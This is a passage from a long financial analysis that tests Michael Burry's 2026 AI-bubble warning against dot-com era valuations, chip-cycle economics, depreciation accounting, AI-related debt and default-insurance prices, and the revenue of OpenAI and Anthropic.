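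The case for Burry's forecast about the Nasdaq-100 is weaker. The Nasdaq Composite, which overlaps heavily with it, had gained about 61% in two years, only 18 points more than the S&P 500, so it was far below the threshold. The main danger to it came from its chip stocks. In the 21 cases where an industry crashed, the US market lost an average of 13% over the two years after the run-up, far less than it lost after March 2000.

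## Share prices measured against profits, 2000 and 2026

Shares were much cheaper relative to expected profits in May 2026 than in March 2000. Technology companies' forward P/E was less than half as high. The most common reply to Burry is that AI companies earn large profits and dot-com companies did not, but most of the large technology companies that crashed after 2000 were profitable too. A low P/E also offers little reassurance if profits are about to fall. Memory makers, which helped lead the 2026 rally, have repeatedly had their profits collapse after a boom.

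### Profitable companies in 2000

Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, made this point about profits in 2025. Dubach recounts in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter* that Burry answered on X by quoting Powell next to Alan Greenspan, an earlier chair, who had said in 2005 that a bubble in home prices did not appear likely. The comparison is a jab at central bankers and doesn't address Powell's point.

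The companies people remember from the dot-com crash, such as the online pet shop Pets.com, lost money until they failed, but they were a small part of the market. Fortune (2025) reports that just before the crash, 12% of the technology and telecom companies in the S&P 500 were losing money, compared with 4% in 2025. Cisco, Intel and Microsoft were profitable, but each still lost more than 60% of its market value because investors had paid too much for those profits.

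### Forward P/Es at the two dates

Different firms can calculate very different P/Es for the same index on the same day. Suppose an index has two companies, each worth $100, and one earns $10 while the other earns $1. Dividing total value by total profit gives a P/E of about 18. Averaging the two companies' P/Es, 10 and 100, gives 55. A comparison between 2000 and 2026 is therefore safest when the same firm calculated both figures.

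J.P. Morgan Asset Management (2026) compares the S&P 500 at its peak on March 24, 2000, with the index on March 31, 2026, near the start of the spring rally. Yardeni QuickTakes' *Leaders, Laggards & Breadth In The Current Bull Market* gives market strategist Ed Yardeni's figures for May, and its *US MARKET CALL* gives his peaks for 2000. Buchbinder's *Using the Late 90s as a Comp, the AI Boom Still Has* gives a second pair of figures for technology. Both strategists were optimistic about technology stocks, but their numbers agree closely.

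| | 2000 peak | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, forward P/E | 25.2 | 19.7 (March 31) | J.P. Morgan Asset Management |
| S&P 500, forward P/E | 25.0 | 21.1 (May) | Yardeni QuickTakes |
| Technology sector, forward P/E | 55.0 | 24.3 (May) | Yardeni QuickTakes |
| Technology sector, forward P/E | 58 | 25 (May) | Buchbinder |
| Ten-year US government bond yield | 6.2% | 4.3% (March 31) | J.P. Morgan Asset Management |

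To reach the P/E of early 2000, technology shares would have had to more than double in May 2026 without any rise in forecast profits. The S&P 500 as a whole was only about 16% cheaper than at the 2000 peak, and nearly all of that difference came from technology. Yardeni's figures show this. In 2000 the technology and communications sectors made up 40.2% of the index's value but only about 24% of its forecast profits. In May 2026 they made up 48.0% of its value and 42.9% of its forecast profits. The P/E of all the other companies was therefore:

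2000: 25.0 × 59.8 / 76.0 = 19.7

2026: 21.1 × 52.0 / 57.1 = 19.2

Outside these two sectors, shares in 2026 cost almost as much relative to forecast profits as they had in 2000. Many investors escaped the worst losses after March 2000 by holding cheaper shares in other industries.

Analysts commonly cite a forward P/E of about 60 for the Nasdaq-100 in March 2000. VCP Scanner's *Nasdaq 100 Valuation Dashboard* (2026) gives 26.8 for May 29, 2026. The two figures come from different providers, but differences in method alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

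The trailing P/E depends more on how it is calculated. Burry put it at 43 after correcting for overstated profits, against about 30 on the usual figures. VCP Scanner lists 41.2 for late May without that correction. Siblis Research's *NASDAQ 100 P/E ratio, CAPE and earnings growth* (2026) lists 32.3 for the end of 2025 and 32.8 for the end of October 2026. It divides total value by total profit and removes accounting gains and losses. The choice of data provider can change the ratio almost as much as Burry's correction.

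The ten largest companies in the S&P 500 made up 41% of its value in mid-May 2026, according to *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The ten largest made up about 27% at the height of the dot-com bubble, according to *The ‘Great Narrowing’* (Frawley, 2026). The top ten in 2026 also earned 34% of the index's profits, so their shares were only moderately more expensive relative to profits than the rest. But because the index was more concentrated, disappointing results at a few of them would hurt an ordinary index fund more than in 2000.

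### Shares compared with bonds

Lower interest rates justify some of what investors paid for shares in 2026. Shares can be compared with bonds using the earnings yield, which is profit divided by price, the inverse of the P/E. In March 2000, the S&P 500's earnings yield was 4.0%, while a ten-year government bond paid 6.2%. Shares yielded 2.2 percentage points less than a safe bond, so buyers were counting heavily on growth.

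*Earnings Insight* of May 8, 2026 put the forward P/E at 21.0 (Butters, 2026), which gives an earnings yield of 4.8%. Ten-year bonds yielded around 4.5%, so shares offered about 0.3 points more. That margin was smaller than the rise in bond yields over the four weeks to May 21, which was more than 0.4 points (Chase, 2026). Shares already looked expensive against medium-grade corporate bonds at the end of March. J.P. Morgan calculated that their earnings yield was 0.3 points below the yield on those bonds, compared with a 30-year average of 0.7 points above it.

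### The forecasts behind the ratio

The low P/Es of 2026 also rely on very optimistic forecasts. In June analysts expected technology companies' profits to grow by 38.0% a year over the following three to five years, according to Yardeni, compared with a peak forecast of 28.7% in 2000. Over four years, profits would multiply by 3.6 at the 2026 rate and by 2.7 at the 2000 rate. In another post, when the forecast stood at 43.5%, Yardeni QuickTakes suggested that the bubble this time might be in analysts' expectations. The forecasts of 2000 were badly wrong. After the crash, the Nasdaq-100's profits fell so far that its trailing P/E rose into the hundreds, even though share prices had collapsed.

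Investors in 2026 were paying less than in 2000 for more optimistic profit forecasts, so they evidently didn't fully believe them. That is reassuring, since people in a mania tend to take such forecasts at face value. But the forecasts had little support from the wider economy. Goldman Sachs analysts cited by Lichtenberg found that estimates of the S&P 500's 2027 profits had risen 8% since the start of the year, though they had hardly changed when AI infrastructure and energy companies were excluded.

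Profit margins were unusually high as well. S&P 500 companies kept 14.7% of their first-quarter sales as profit, the most since FactSet, the data firm that publishes *Earnings Insight*, began tracking the figure in 2009. The five-year average was 12.3%. If margins fell back to that average and sales matched the forecasts, the forward P/E would be:

21.0 × 14.7 / 12.3 = 25.1

This calculation gives the same P/E as in March 2000. It probably overstates the danger, because one-off gains inflated the first-quarter margin and the forecasts are unlikely to assume they will recur. Still, even without a recession, an ordinary decline in margins would remove much of the gap in P/E between the two dates.

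### Cisco in 2000 and Nvidia in 2026

After Nvidia sent analysts a memo disputing his criticisms, Burry wrote, "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron. It is clearly Cisco." Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after faking much of its profit. Cisco's profits were real, and so was the demand for its equipment while the internet was being built.

| | Cisco, March 2000 | Nvidia, late May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
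| Market value | about $555 billion | about $5.45 trillion |
| Trailing P/E | over 200 | 43, or about 34 with the latest quarter |
| Forward P/E | over 100 | 24 |

Dubach puts Cisco's forward P/E at around 200, but the usual estimate is a little over 100. Dubach's figure fits the profit Cisco reported for the financial year then under way much better than it fits analysts' forecasts.

The Miami Herald gives Nvidia's trailing P/E as 43, which must leave out the results Nvidia published on May 20. At a market value of $5.45 trillion, a P/E of 43 implies a yearly profit of $127 billion, but NVIDIA (2026) reported $101 billion for the latest two quarters alone. The two quarters before them added about $58 billion, so the P/E was about 34, or about 38 without recent gains on Nvidia's stakes in other companies. If profit without those gains stayed at the latest quarter's level, Nvidia would earn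 $182 billion over the next four quarters, for a P/E of about 30 at the same market value.

Cisco's later history shows how much the starting price matters. Cisco earned about $0.36 a share in its 2000 financial year and about $2.55 in 2025, a sevenfold increase. Yet its shares didn't close above their March 2000 high of about $80 until December 2025, almost 26 years later. (Dubach says nearly 24.) Because profit grew while the share price only returned to its old high, the P/E fell from more than 200 to about 31. If Nvidia's forward P/E fell by the same proportion, it would be between 3 and 4, which is hard to imagine for a company that is still growing.

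A crash like Cisco's would therefore need a large fall in Nvidia's profits. Cisco had one of those too. Dubach writes that it stayed profitable, but it lost about $1 billion in its 2001 financial year after customers stopped ordering and it wrote off unsold equipment. Suppose that Nvidia's expected profit halved and investors then paid 15 times profit instead of 24:

0.5 × 15 / 24 = 0.31

The shares would lose 69% of their value. Nvidia was far cheaper relative to its profits than Cisco had been, but investors who paid that price were still counting on customers to keep buying, an assumption Burry disputes.

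Some chip companies were much closer to Cisco's P/E. Intel earned $0.29 a share in the first quarter, according to Butters, or $1.16 at an annual rate. Its May 8 share price of $124.90 was 108 times that. Buyers expected a recovery that had barely begun to show in Intel's profits.

### The cyclically adjusted P/E

The economist Robert Shiller developed a P/E that doesn't depend on forecasts or on a single good year. The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, compares today's price with a decade of profits:

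CAPE = price / average of the last ten years' inflation-adjusted profits

A company that earned $10 a share, after inflation, in each of nine years and $30 in the tenth would have an average profit of $12 a share. At a share price of $480, its ordinary trailing P/E would be 16 and its CAPE would be 40. The CAPE would be the better guide if profit then fell back towards $12, while the ordinary P/E would be better if the company could go on earning $30.

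Tully reports that the S&P 500's CAPE stood at 40.3 on May 11, 2026. It had been above 40 in only 21 earlier months, all between January 1999 and September 2000. ETF Trends puts its average since 1900 at 17 and its peak near 44, in December 1999. The May 2026 reading was within 10% of that peak.

The consultancy Capital Economics gives the CAPE more weight than the forward P/E, partly because it doubts that recent profit growth can last, according to *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom, strategist says*. The case against the CAPE is that the largest companies of 2026 may be permanently more profitable than those of 2016, in which case a ten-year average of profits would keep understating what they can earn.

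High CAPEs have tended to precede poor returns over the next ten years or so. Tully writes that the S&P 500 did not regain its September 2000 level until February 2013. But according to J.P. Morgan's figures, the index passed its 2000 peak in October 2007, then fell 57% by March 2009.

The CAPE has been a poor guide to timing. It first passed 40 in January 1999, and the Nasdaq Composite roughly doubled between the end of that month and its peak in March 2000. The CAPE also reached almost 39 in late 2021. The S&P 500 fell 25% in 2022, but by May 8, 2026, it was 54% above its January 2022 peak. There is also little evidence from readings above 40, because the 21 months all belong to one bubble.

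Capital Economics also uses a version that takes interest rates into account:

excess CAPE yield = 1 / CAPE − ten-year bond yield after inflation

In early 2000 bonds paid nearly 4% after inflation, so the result was about −1.7%, and shares went on to return less than bonds. With J.P. Morgan's figure of 1.8% for bonds at the end of March 2026, a CAPE of 40.3 gives about +0.7%. That suggests shares will do slightly better than government bonds over the next decade, which is a weak reason to own them but much less alarming than the figure for 2000.

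### Low P/Es at the top of the memory cycle

Profits at the S&P 500's chip makers doubled in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but J.P. Morgan put their forward P/E at 18.0 at the end of March, below the index's 19.7. In April, according to Yardeni QuickTakes, chip makers made up 41.9% of the technology sector's value and 47.1% of its forecast profits. Either the shares were underpriced or investors expected profits to fall.

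Investors have good reason to expect memory makers' profits to fall after a boom. Memory chips are largely interchangeable, so their price depends on supply and demand across the whole industry. Shortages like the one in 2026 tend to end when new factories open, often just as customers are using up chips they had hoarded. A memory maker's P/E is lowest when its profit is at its peak and has the furthest to fall.

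Suppose a memory maker's shares cost $400 and it earns $40 a share in a boom. Its P/E is 10. If its normal profit is $5, the same price is 80 times normal profit. At 20 times normal profit the share would be worth $100, plus whatever extra the company earns while the boom lasts. Each boom year brings in $35 more than a normal one, so the boom would have to last more than eight years to justify the price:

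($400 − $100) / $35 = 8.6 years

If the boom instead permanently raised normal profit to $20, $400 would be a fair price. Whether $400 is too high depends on which profit is normal, and the P/E of 10 doesn't show that.

Micron's figures leave almost as much room for disagreement. It earned $12.20 a share in the quarter that Butters counts as the first of 2026, against $1.56 a year earlier. Its shares closed at $746.79 on May 8:

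| Profit assumed to be normal | Profit per year | P/E on May 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter, times four | $48.80 | 15 |
| Same quarter a year earlier, times four | $6.24 | 120 |

Micron would have to earn about $37 a share in an average year, three quarters of its record pace, to be worth $746.79 a share at 20 times that profit. It earned about $12 a share in its 2018 financial year, the peak of an earlier memory boom.

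That boom illustrates the trap. In late May 2018 Micron's shares cost just over $60, about six times the past year's profit. They more than halved by December, and within two years profit had fallen to less than $3 a share. The next downturn was worse, and Micron lost $5.8 billion in the 2023 financial year. The shares had bottomed near $50 in late 2022, before most of those losses, so investors who waited for a low P/E missed the start of the recovery.

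Someone who bought Micron shares at their 2018 peak and kept them had about 12 times as much money by May 2026. By then the company was earning about as much in a quarter as it had in all of its 2018 financial year, so selling in 2018 paid off only for those who bought back in time.

### Whether contracts have changed the cycle

Optimists argue that AI has made demand for memory larger and steadier. Their best evidence is the two-year contracts that the three big DRAM makers were drawing up with customers. In earlier cycles buyers could cut orders within months, but a binding contract keeps the factories busy even if demand weakens.

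Nvidia has $119 billion in supply obligations to TSMC, which makes its processors, and can't cancel them, according to the Miami Herald. Nvidia's cost of sales in the latest quarter was $20.5 billion, so the commitments cover almost six quarters of production at that rate. They give suppliers more certainty than a forecast would, but if AI companies stopped buying, Nvidia would be left with chips it couldn't sell.

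Share prices were justified only if boom profits lasted much longer than two years. In the example of the $400 share, a contract that guaranteed two more boom years would add $70 to the $100 that the share is worth in normal times, for a total of $170, less than half the price. If the contract fixed the quantity but let the price follow the market, it would keep the factories running without protecting profits.

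Even fixed prices may not hold. Makers of solar panels signed long contracts for polysilicon, their main raw material, during a shortage in the 2000s. After its price collapsed, many of them renegotiated or defaulted. Suppliers could sue, but a bankrupt customer was no use to them. The largest buyers of memory in 2026 were much richer than the solar companies and could afford to honor their contracts, so a glut would probably hurt memory makers later than in past cycles. But a delay of a year or two would not be enough to justify paying 15 times record profits for their shares.

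## Whether the spending and profits behind the rally could last

Burry's fourth premise was that the profits and spending behind the rally would not last. His complaints about accounting are partly right, but the problems he identified are too small to justify his figure for how expensive the Nasdaq-100 was. His worries about debt look better founded. By early December 2026, investors were treating Oracle, one of the biggest builders of AI data centers, as a risky borrower. Demand for AI had meanwhile kept growing, and Anthropic's annualized sales were nine times their level at the end of 2025.

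### How long servers last

A company that bought $120 billion of servers would record a cost of $20 billion a year if it expected to use them for six years, or $40 billion a year if it expected to use them for three. It would pay the same cash either way, but the six-year schedule would raise its profit by $20 billion in each of the first three years and lower it by $20 billion in each of the next three.

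For a company that starts buying $120 billion of servers every year, the costs add up like this:

| Year | Yearly cost, six-year schedule | Yearly cost, three-year schedule | Difference in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 | $40 billion | $80 billion | $40 billion |
| 3 | $60 billion | $120 billion | $60 billion |
| 4 | $80 billion | $120 billion | $40 billion |
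| 5 | $100 billion | $120 billion | $20 billion |
| 6 | $120 billion | $120 billion | none |

A long depreciation schedule therefore raises reported profits most while spending is growing, as it was in 2026. Once spending has been level for long enough, the length of the schedule no longer affects them.

In November 2025 Burry estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He said companies had stretched their depreciation schedules from about three years to as many as six. *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Burry expected this to inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta.

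The companies did lengthen the periods over which they spread the cost of servers. Meta used four to five years until 2024, then moved to 5.5 years for some servers in January 2025. SiliconANGLE reports that the three biggest cloud companies assumed their servers would last six years, and predicts that faster chip releases will push them towards five. Amazon had already cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025.

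Meta estimated that its own change would lower its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion, roughly 4% of the previous year's pre-tax profit. Burry's figure is much higher because he thinks the chips last only two or three years, and because he applied that lifespan to the far larger purchases still to come. *The Economist* calculated in September 2025 that a three-year schedule would reduce yearly pre-tax profits at five big technology companies by $26 billion, or about 8%. A two-year schedule would double the reduction. Burry's $176 billion averages about $59 billion a year over three years, which is plausible for companies that were adding servers so quickly.

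These estimates are all too small to support the P/E of 43 that Burry gave for the Nasdaq-100 in May, which requires profits 30% lower than reported. Even at Meta, one of the two companies he singled out, an overstatement of 20.8% means that true profits are only 17% lower. Burry also objects to how companies account for paying employees in shares, and that adjustment would have to make up much of the difference. Nvidia disputed his figures on this too. In a memo quoted by SemiWiki, it said it had spent $91 billion on share buybacks since 2018, not $112.5 billion as Burry claimed, and that he appeared to have included taxes on employees' shares by mistake.

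The depreciation complaint also applies mainly to the companies that buy chips, whereas chip makers led the 2026 rally. If Nvidia's chips last only three years, its reported profits are still correct. Customers would have to replace the chips sooner, which would increase Nvidia's sales for as long as they could afford it. Nvidia's sales could later fall, though, if customers are counting on six years of income from each chip and order fewer when they learn that it won't last that long.

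### What older chips still earn

Nvidia's memo said that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because they really do use them for that long. Its example was the A100, a chip from 2020 that was still in heavy use, according to American Bazaar. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that A100s shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization", as quoted in Stocktwits' *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt*. (Nvidia launched the chip in 2020, so the oldest were closer to five and a half.)

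Analysts outside Nvidia agreed. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein said that five-year-old A100s could still earn "comfortable" profit margins and that cloud providers had rented out nearly all of theirs, according to Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate*. The research firm Alpine Macro, cited by Fortune (2025), reported that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and that Google was running its own AI chips at full capacity after seven or eight years. The firm said older chips stay useful because they are often good enough for inference, the work of answering users' requests, even when they are too slow for training new models.

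Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, put a chip's economic life at only one to two years. He argued that old chips were in heavy use because a few companies were using investors' money to sell computing below cost. He said some of the demand would disappear if those companies raised their prices.

A chip can also stay busy while losing value quickly. Suppose a chip is used for six years, earning $10,000 in the first year and 30% less each year after that as better chips arrive. It earns about $29,400 in total, about three quarters of it in the first three years. Spreading the purchase price evenly over six years charges only half of it to those three years, so early profits are overstated even though Nvidia is right about how long the chip lasts. Webull's article makes a similar case for accelerated depreciation, which charges more of the cost to the early years.

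The A100's record may not carry over to newer chips either. Nvidia sold far fewer chips in 2020 than in 2026, and the A100s aged during a shortage, when customers would rent almost any chip. Owners of the 2026 chips may have to rent them out in a market with plenty of newer ones.

Jim Morrow of Callodine Capital told Roytburg that data centers in California and Virginia were idle while they waited for grid connections, and that $35 billion of unpowered chips lost $1 billion of value a month. That rate assumes the chips last about three years, which is the point in dispute. But companies normally start depreciating equipment only when it is ready for use, so chips can age in an unpowered building without reducing reported profits.

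### Nvidia's customers and the bullwhip

Hyperscalers buy about half of what Nvidia sells to data centers, a customer concentration that Burry called "off the charts" in his May 22 post. He worried about a bullwhip effect, in which suppliers expand to meet orders inflated by a temporary phase of AI training. He saw no problem with Nvidia's inventory, which other critics were watching, and considered its growing stock of raw materials normal for a company preparing to sell a new chip.

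An example shows how the bullwhip effect works. A cloud company has 100,000 chips and replaces a fifth of them every year. The chip designer that supplies it keeps half a year's orders in stock. Demand for computing is steady in the first year, grows by 10% in the second, and stays at the new level in the third.

| | Steady demand | Demand grows 10% | Demand stays level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | 100,000 | 110,000 | 110,000 |
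| Cloud company's orders | 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Chip designer's orders from its factory | 20,000 | 35,000 | 15,000 |

In the second year the cloud company needs 10,000 extra chips on top of its usual replacements, so its orders rise by 50%. The designer fills these orders and also adds 5,000 chips to its stock, so the factory's orders rise by 75%. When growth stops, the designer sells a third fewer chips and runs its stock back down. The factory's orders fall by 57%, although people are using as much computing as before.

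If the designer had promised to buy 35,000 chips again in the third year, the factory would be safe, but the designer would have 15,000 chips it couldn't sell. Nvidia's $119 billion of supply obligations expose it to the same risk.

Burry expected demand for training to fall, which is worse than the level demand in the example. The counterargument is that demand for inference would replace it. Alpine Macro expected demand for inference to grow much faster than demand for training, and people who pay to use AI models are paying for inference. Nvidia disclosed in 2025 that it had more than $500 billion of data-center orders for 2025 and 2026, which Bank of America's analysts cited as a sign that spending remained strong.

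By October 2026, five months after Burry's post, demand for AI computing had not fallen. Companies wanted more than suppliers could provide, and prices were rising. But the bullwhip effect is strongest during a shortage, because customers who expect to receive only part of an order tend to ask for more than they need. Nobody can therefore tell from Nvidia's order book how much of the demand will remain once chips are easy to get.

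### Profits from stakes in AI companies

Some of the profits that technology companies reported in early 2026 came from their stakes in AI startups. Suppose a company pays $10 billion for a tenth of a startup, which later raises money from other investors at a $300 billion valuation. Accounting rules generally require the company to revalue its stake at $30 billion and report the $20 billion gain as profit, even though it has received no cash. If a later round values the startup at $200 billion, the company has to report a $10 billion loss.

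The finance scholar Baolian Wang estimated that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia together reported $69.2 billion of income from outside their main businesses in the first quarter, mostly from such gains. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a blog post that collects warnings about AI, quotes Wang's conclusion that this raised the S&P 500's profits for the quarter by about 12%. Reported profits had grown by nearly 29%:

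1.29 / 1.12 = 1.15

Without the gains, growth was about 15%, close to the five-year average of 16%. That calculation probably overstates their effect a little, because companies report the gains before tax. After tax at the US rate of 21%, the boost was closer to 9% and underlying growth about 18%.

The estimate supports Burry's complaint about overstated profits better than depreciation does, at least for that quarter. But Micron, Intel and most other chip makers had no large stakes in AI startups, so their profits came from selling chips.

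When a startup's price rises, the companies that own shares in it report higher profits, which can lift their own share prices and make it easier for them to invest again. A fall in the startup's price can have the opposite effect. In December the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing both the amount and the valuation it sought. If new investors paid less than the value existing shareholders had recorded for their stakes, some of those shareholders would have to report losses.

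Anthropic's shareholders were in a better position. The company went public in November, and its shares were 45% above their offering price on December 4, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Alphabet and Amazon own Anthropic shares, so now that those shares trade publicly, the two companies' profits will probably rise and fall with the share price.

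### Borrowing compared with 1999–2000

On May 18, a week after he told readers to sell, Burry turned to how AI companies were raising money. *Michael Burry Warns Of AI Debt Frenzy* (Jain, 2026) gives Burry's figures, some of which came from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Rating agencies consider investment-grade bonds fairly safe. High-yield, or junk, bonds are riskier and pay more interest.

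| Share of all money raised | AI companies, 2026 | Dot-com era |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | 87% | under 40% for internet companies, about 80% for technology, media and telecom (1999) |
| Investment-grade bonds | nearly half | 25–30% for technology, media and telecom (2000) |
| High-yield bonds | 38% | 40–50% for technology, media and telecom (2000) |

The headline comparison, between AI's 87% share of venture capital in 2026 and internet companies' share of less than 40% in 1999, is the least fair. By 2026 AI was part of what nearly every technology startup did, whereas the "internet companies" category left out much of the technology industry of 1999. AI's share in 2026 was only slightly higher than the broader group's 80%.

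The bond figures are more worrying, because AI's share of investment-grade borrowing was well above the share that technology, media and telecom companies had in 2000. Burry noted that more than $100 billion of the investment-grade bonds issued in 1999 and 2000 had fallen to junk by 2002. He also argued that AI's 38% share of high-yield bonds "belies the idea" that its debt was cleaner than that of the dot-com era. But a share of the bond market doesn't measure the borrowers' quality. Microsoft and Alphabet can repay their bonds from businesses that were profitable long before the AI boom, whereas many telecom companies in 2000 relied on networks with few customers.

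A good credit rating didn't always mean a company was safe in that period. WorldCom, one of the largest US telephone companies, kept its investment-grade rating until about two months before it went bankrupt in July 2002.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

In 1999 and 2000, makers of telecom equipment lent money to the companies that bought it. Lucent, the largest in the United States, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by late 2000, roughly a quarter of its yearly sales. A supplier that lends $100 million to a customer can report $100 million of sales as soon as the customer spends it on the supplier's equipment. If the customer then fails, as many of these did, the supplier loses both the loan and the future orders.

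In the AI boom, suppliers more often buy shares in their customers. In September 2025, Nvidia pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Two months later, Nvidia announced a $10 billion investment in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that the company had not yet paid out any of the money and that the planned investments were a "tiny percentage" of its revenue. Nvidia's memo added that AI startups raised most of their capital from other investors. The Anthropic deal fits that description. Even if Anthropic had spent all $10 billion from Nvidia on its $30 billion Microsoft contract, it would have needed another $20 billion from elsewhere. Some of the contract also pays for buildings, power and Microsoft's profit.

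Burry broadened his criticism in August 2026. *Michael Burry Says the AI Buildout Is Repeating 2008* (Moadel, 2026) quotes him as saying that a growing share of Nvidia's future revenue was "majority financed in a circular arrangement". (The article's summary makes a much stronger claim, about most of Nvidia's revenue.) Burry pointed to insurers owned by technology firms and to separate companies that borrow to build data centers, which keeps the debt out of the accounts of the companies that use the centers. Such structures make it hard for outsiders to calculate the total debt, and therefore to check Burry's claim.

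The circular flow of money is clearest in cloud computing contracts. The pseudonymous analyst Groundbreaker, quoted in *Portents Of Doom*, estimated that Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon had signed contracts for about $2.1 trillion of future sales. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of that total, and for between 43% and 54% of each cloud company's contracts. The cloud companies' chip orders therefore depend heavily on whether these two young companies can pay their bills.

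### The price of default insurance

Oracle was more exposed than the other three because it had less cash of its own. Its contracts for future sales came to $638 billion, and Groundbreaker put OpenAI's part at about $300 billion. To build the data centers it had promised, Oracle planned to spend $70 billion in its 2027 financial year and to raise $40 billion by selling bonds and shares, according to Moadel.

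It spent $28.5 billion, two fifths of that plan, in the first quarter. 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026) reports that Oracle then had $125.3 billion of debt and $288 billion of data-center leases that had not yet begun. Including its investments, the company had spent $5.4 billion more than it took in, and management did not expect that to reverse until the second half of the 2028 financial year.

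Investors can insure a company's debt by buying credit default swaps, the contracts Burry used to bet against mortgages. Ehsan (2026), in *Michael Burry Is Almost All Long*, reports that five-year swaps on Oracle's debt cost 316 basis points a year in mid-November, or $316,000 a year to insure $10 million, up from 76 basis points a year earlier. The price for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and has borrowed heavily to buy them, was 1,145 basis points.

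Groundbreaker converted these prices into the chance of a default within five years. Traders usually assume that lenders lose 60% of their money when a company defaults. The calculation is then:

chance of default = 1 − e^(−5 × yearly price / 60%)

Oracle: 1 − e^(−5 × 3.16 / 60) = 23%

CoreWeave: 1 − e^(−5 × 11.45 / 60) = 61%

These figures overstate the risk because sellers of insurance charge more than they expect to lose. That autumn, many lenders were also buying protection against the whole AI sector, often through Oracle's swaps, which raised the swaps' price. The overall rise in insurance costs is harder to dismiss. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) reported that the cost of insuring US technology debt had already reached record levels in October. In the same month, an S&P Global analyst told CNBC that a price above 1,000 basis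 points, like CoreWeave's, is generally a sign of distress (Owen, 2026, *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt*).

The price of insuring Oracle's debt rose to 356 on November 25 and to a record 384.87 on December 4. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* reports that S&P still rated the company one step above junk on December 4. The formula gives a 27% chance of default at that day's price.

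Expensive credit can reduce chip orders even if nobody defaults. A data center that earns $10 million a year in rent for 15 years is worth $97 million to an investor who wants a 6% return, but only $86 million to one who wants 8%. Lenders will then lend less against it, and some projects won't get built. Groundbreaker made this argument in an essay that Burry had told his followers they must read. It looked at 25 data-center campuses worth about $207 billion and estimated that the rise in default-insurance prices had removed 16% of their value as collateral.

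### The hyperscalers' cash flow

The largest hyperscalers were much stronger financially than Oracle. In their 2025 financial years, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together generated more than $500 billion in cash from operations. Even without growth, that would have covered most of the $700 billion or more that the biggest technology companies planned to spend in 2026. Telecom companies in 2000 had no comparable source of cash, so a slower bond market was enough to stop their spending.

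The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, wrote in its 2026 annual report that the five largest hyperscalers would spend over a trillion dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026. This spending was outpacing their earnings and spare cash, and some were borrowing to cover the difference. The bank also suggested that they might overspend because each company has an incentive to outspend the others if it believes that only a few will dominate AI. Together, they can then invest more than the whole market will ever pay back.

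Hyperscalers' strong cash flow protects their lenders better than it protects chip makers. A hyperscaler whose AI business disappoints can return to generating large amounts of cash within a year or two by stopping construction and cancelling chip orders.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies' customers ultimately have to pay for the data centers. J.P. Morgan's analysts expected $5 trillion of AI investment over five years and estimated that the industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue to justify it. The consultancy Bain put the required revenue at $2 trillion. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and Anthropic had $4 billion.

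By the autumn of 2026 their combined sales were running at about $131 billion a year, a fifth of J.P. Morgan's target. Most of that came from Anthropic, whose rate reached $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It had been $30 billion in April. This growth is the best evidence against Burry's view that the demand was temporary, because it reflects what customers paid and depends little on accounting choices.

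Anthropic's revenue growth was slowing in percentage terms but still speeding up in dollars. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, reported that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, added that this growth was slower than before and that the company returned to an operating loss. In dollars, annualized revenue rose by six to seven billion a month before April and by seven to eight billion a month afterwards.

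Anthropic needed that growth to continue. It had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That averages a little over $100 billion a year, before staff and other costs. Sales would have to rise by about a third to match that average, which is less than they had grown in a single quarter. But if sales stayed at the October level, Anthropic could not meet its commitments without raising more money.

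OpenAI's annualized sales were about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from the end of September and about 20% below the company's target, according to Forlini. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times the figure of a year earlier, according to *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026). OpenAI still had an adjusted operating loss of $1.09 for every dollar of sales that quarter, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter.

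The Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of the model GPT-6.2, and Google and Anthropic were competing hard for the same customers. OpenAI said it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualized sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter. If customers were only moving to its rivals, total demand for chips would not necessarily fall, since Anthropic and Google also need them.

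Oracle and its lenders can't switch customers as easily, because they built data centers specifically for OpenAI. That is why the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default jumped on the day the news came out. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and had about $130 billion left, enough for almost three years at that rate, but data-center leases often run for 15 years or more.

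## Burry's advice to sell, and his own trades

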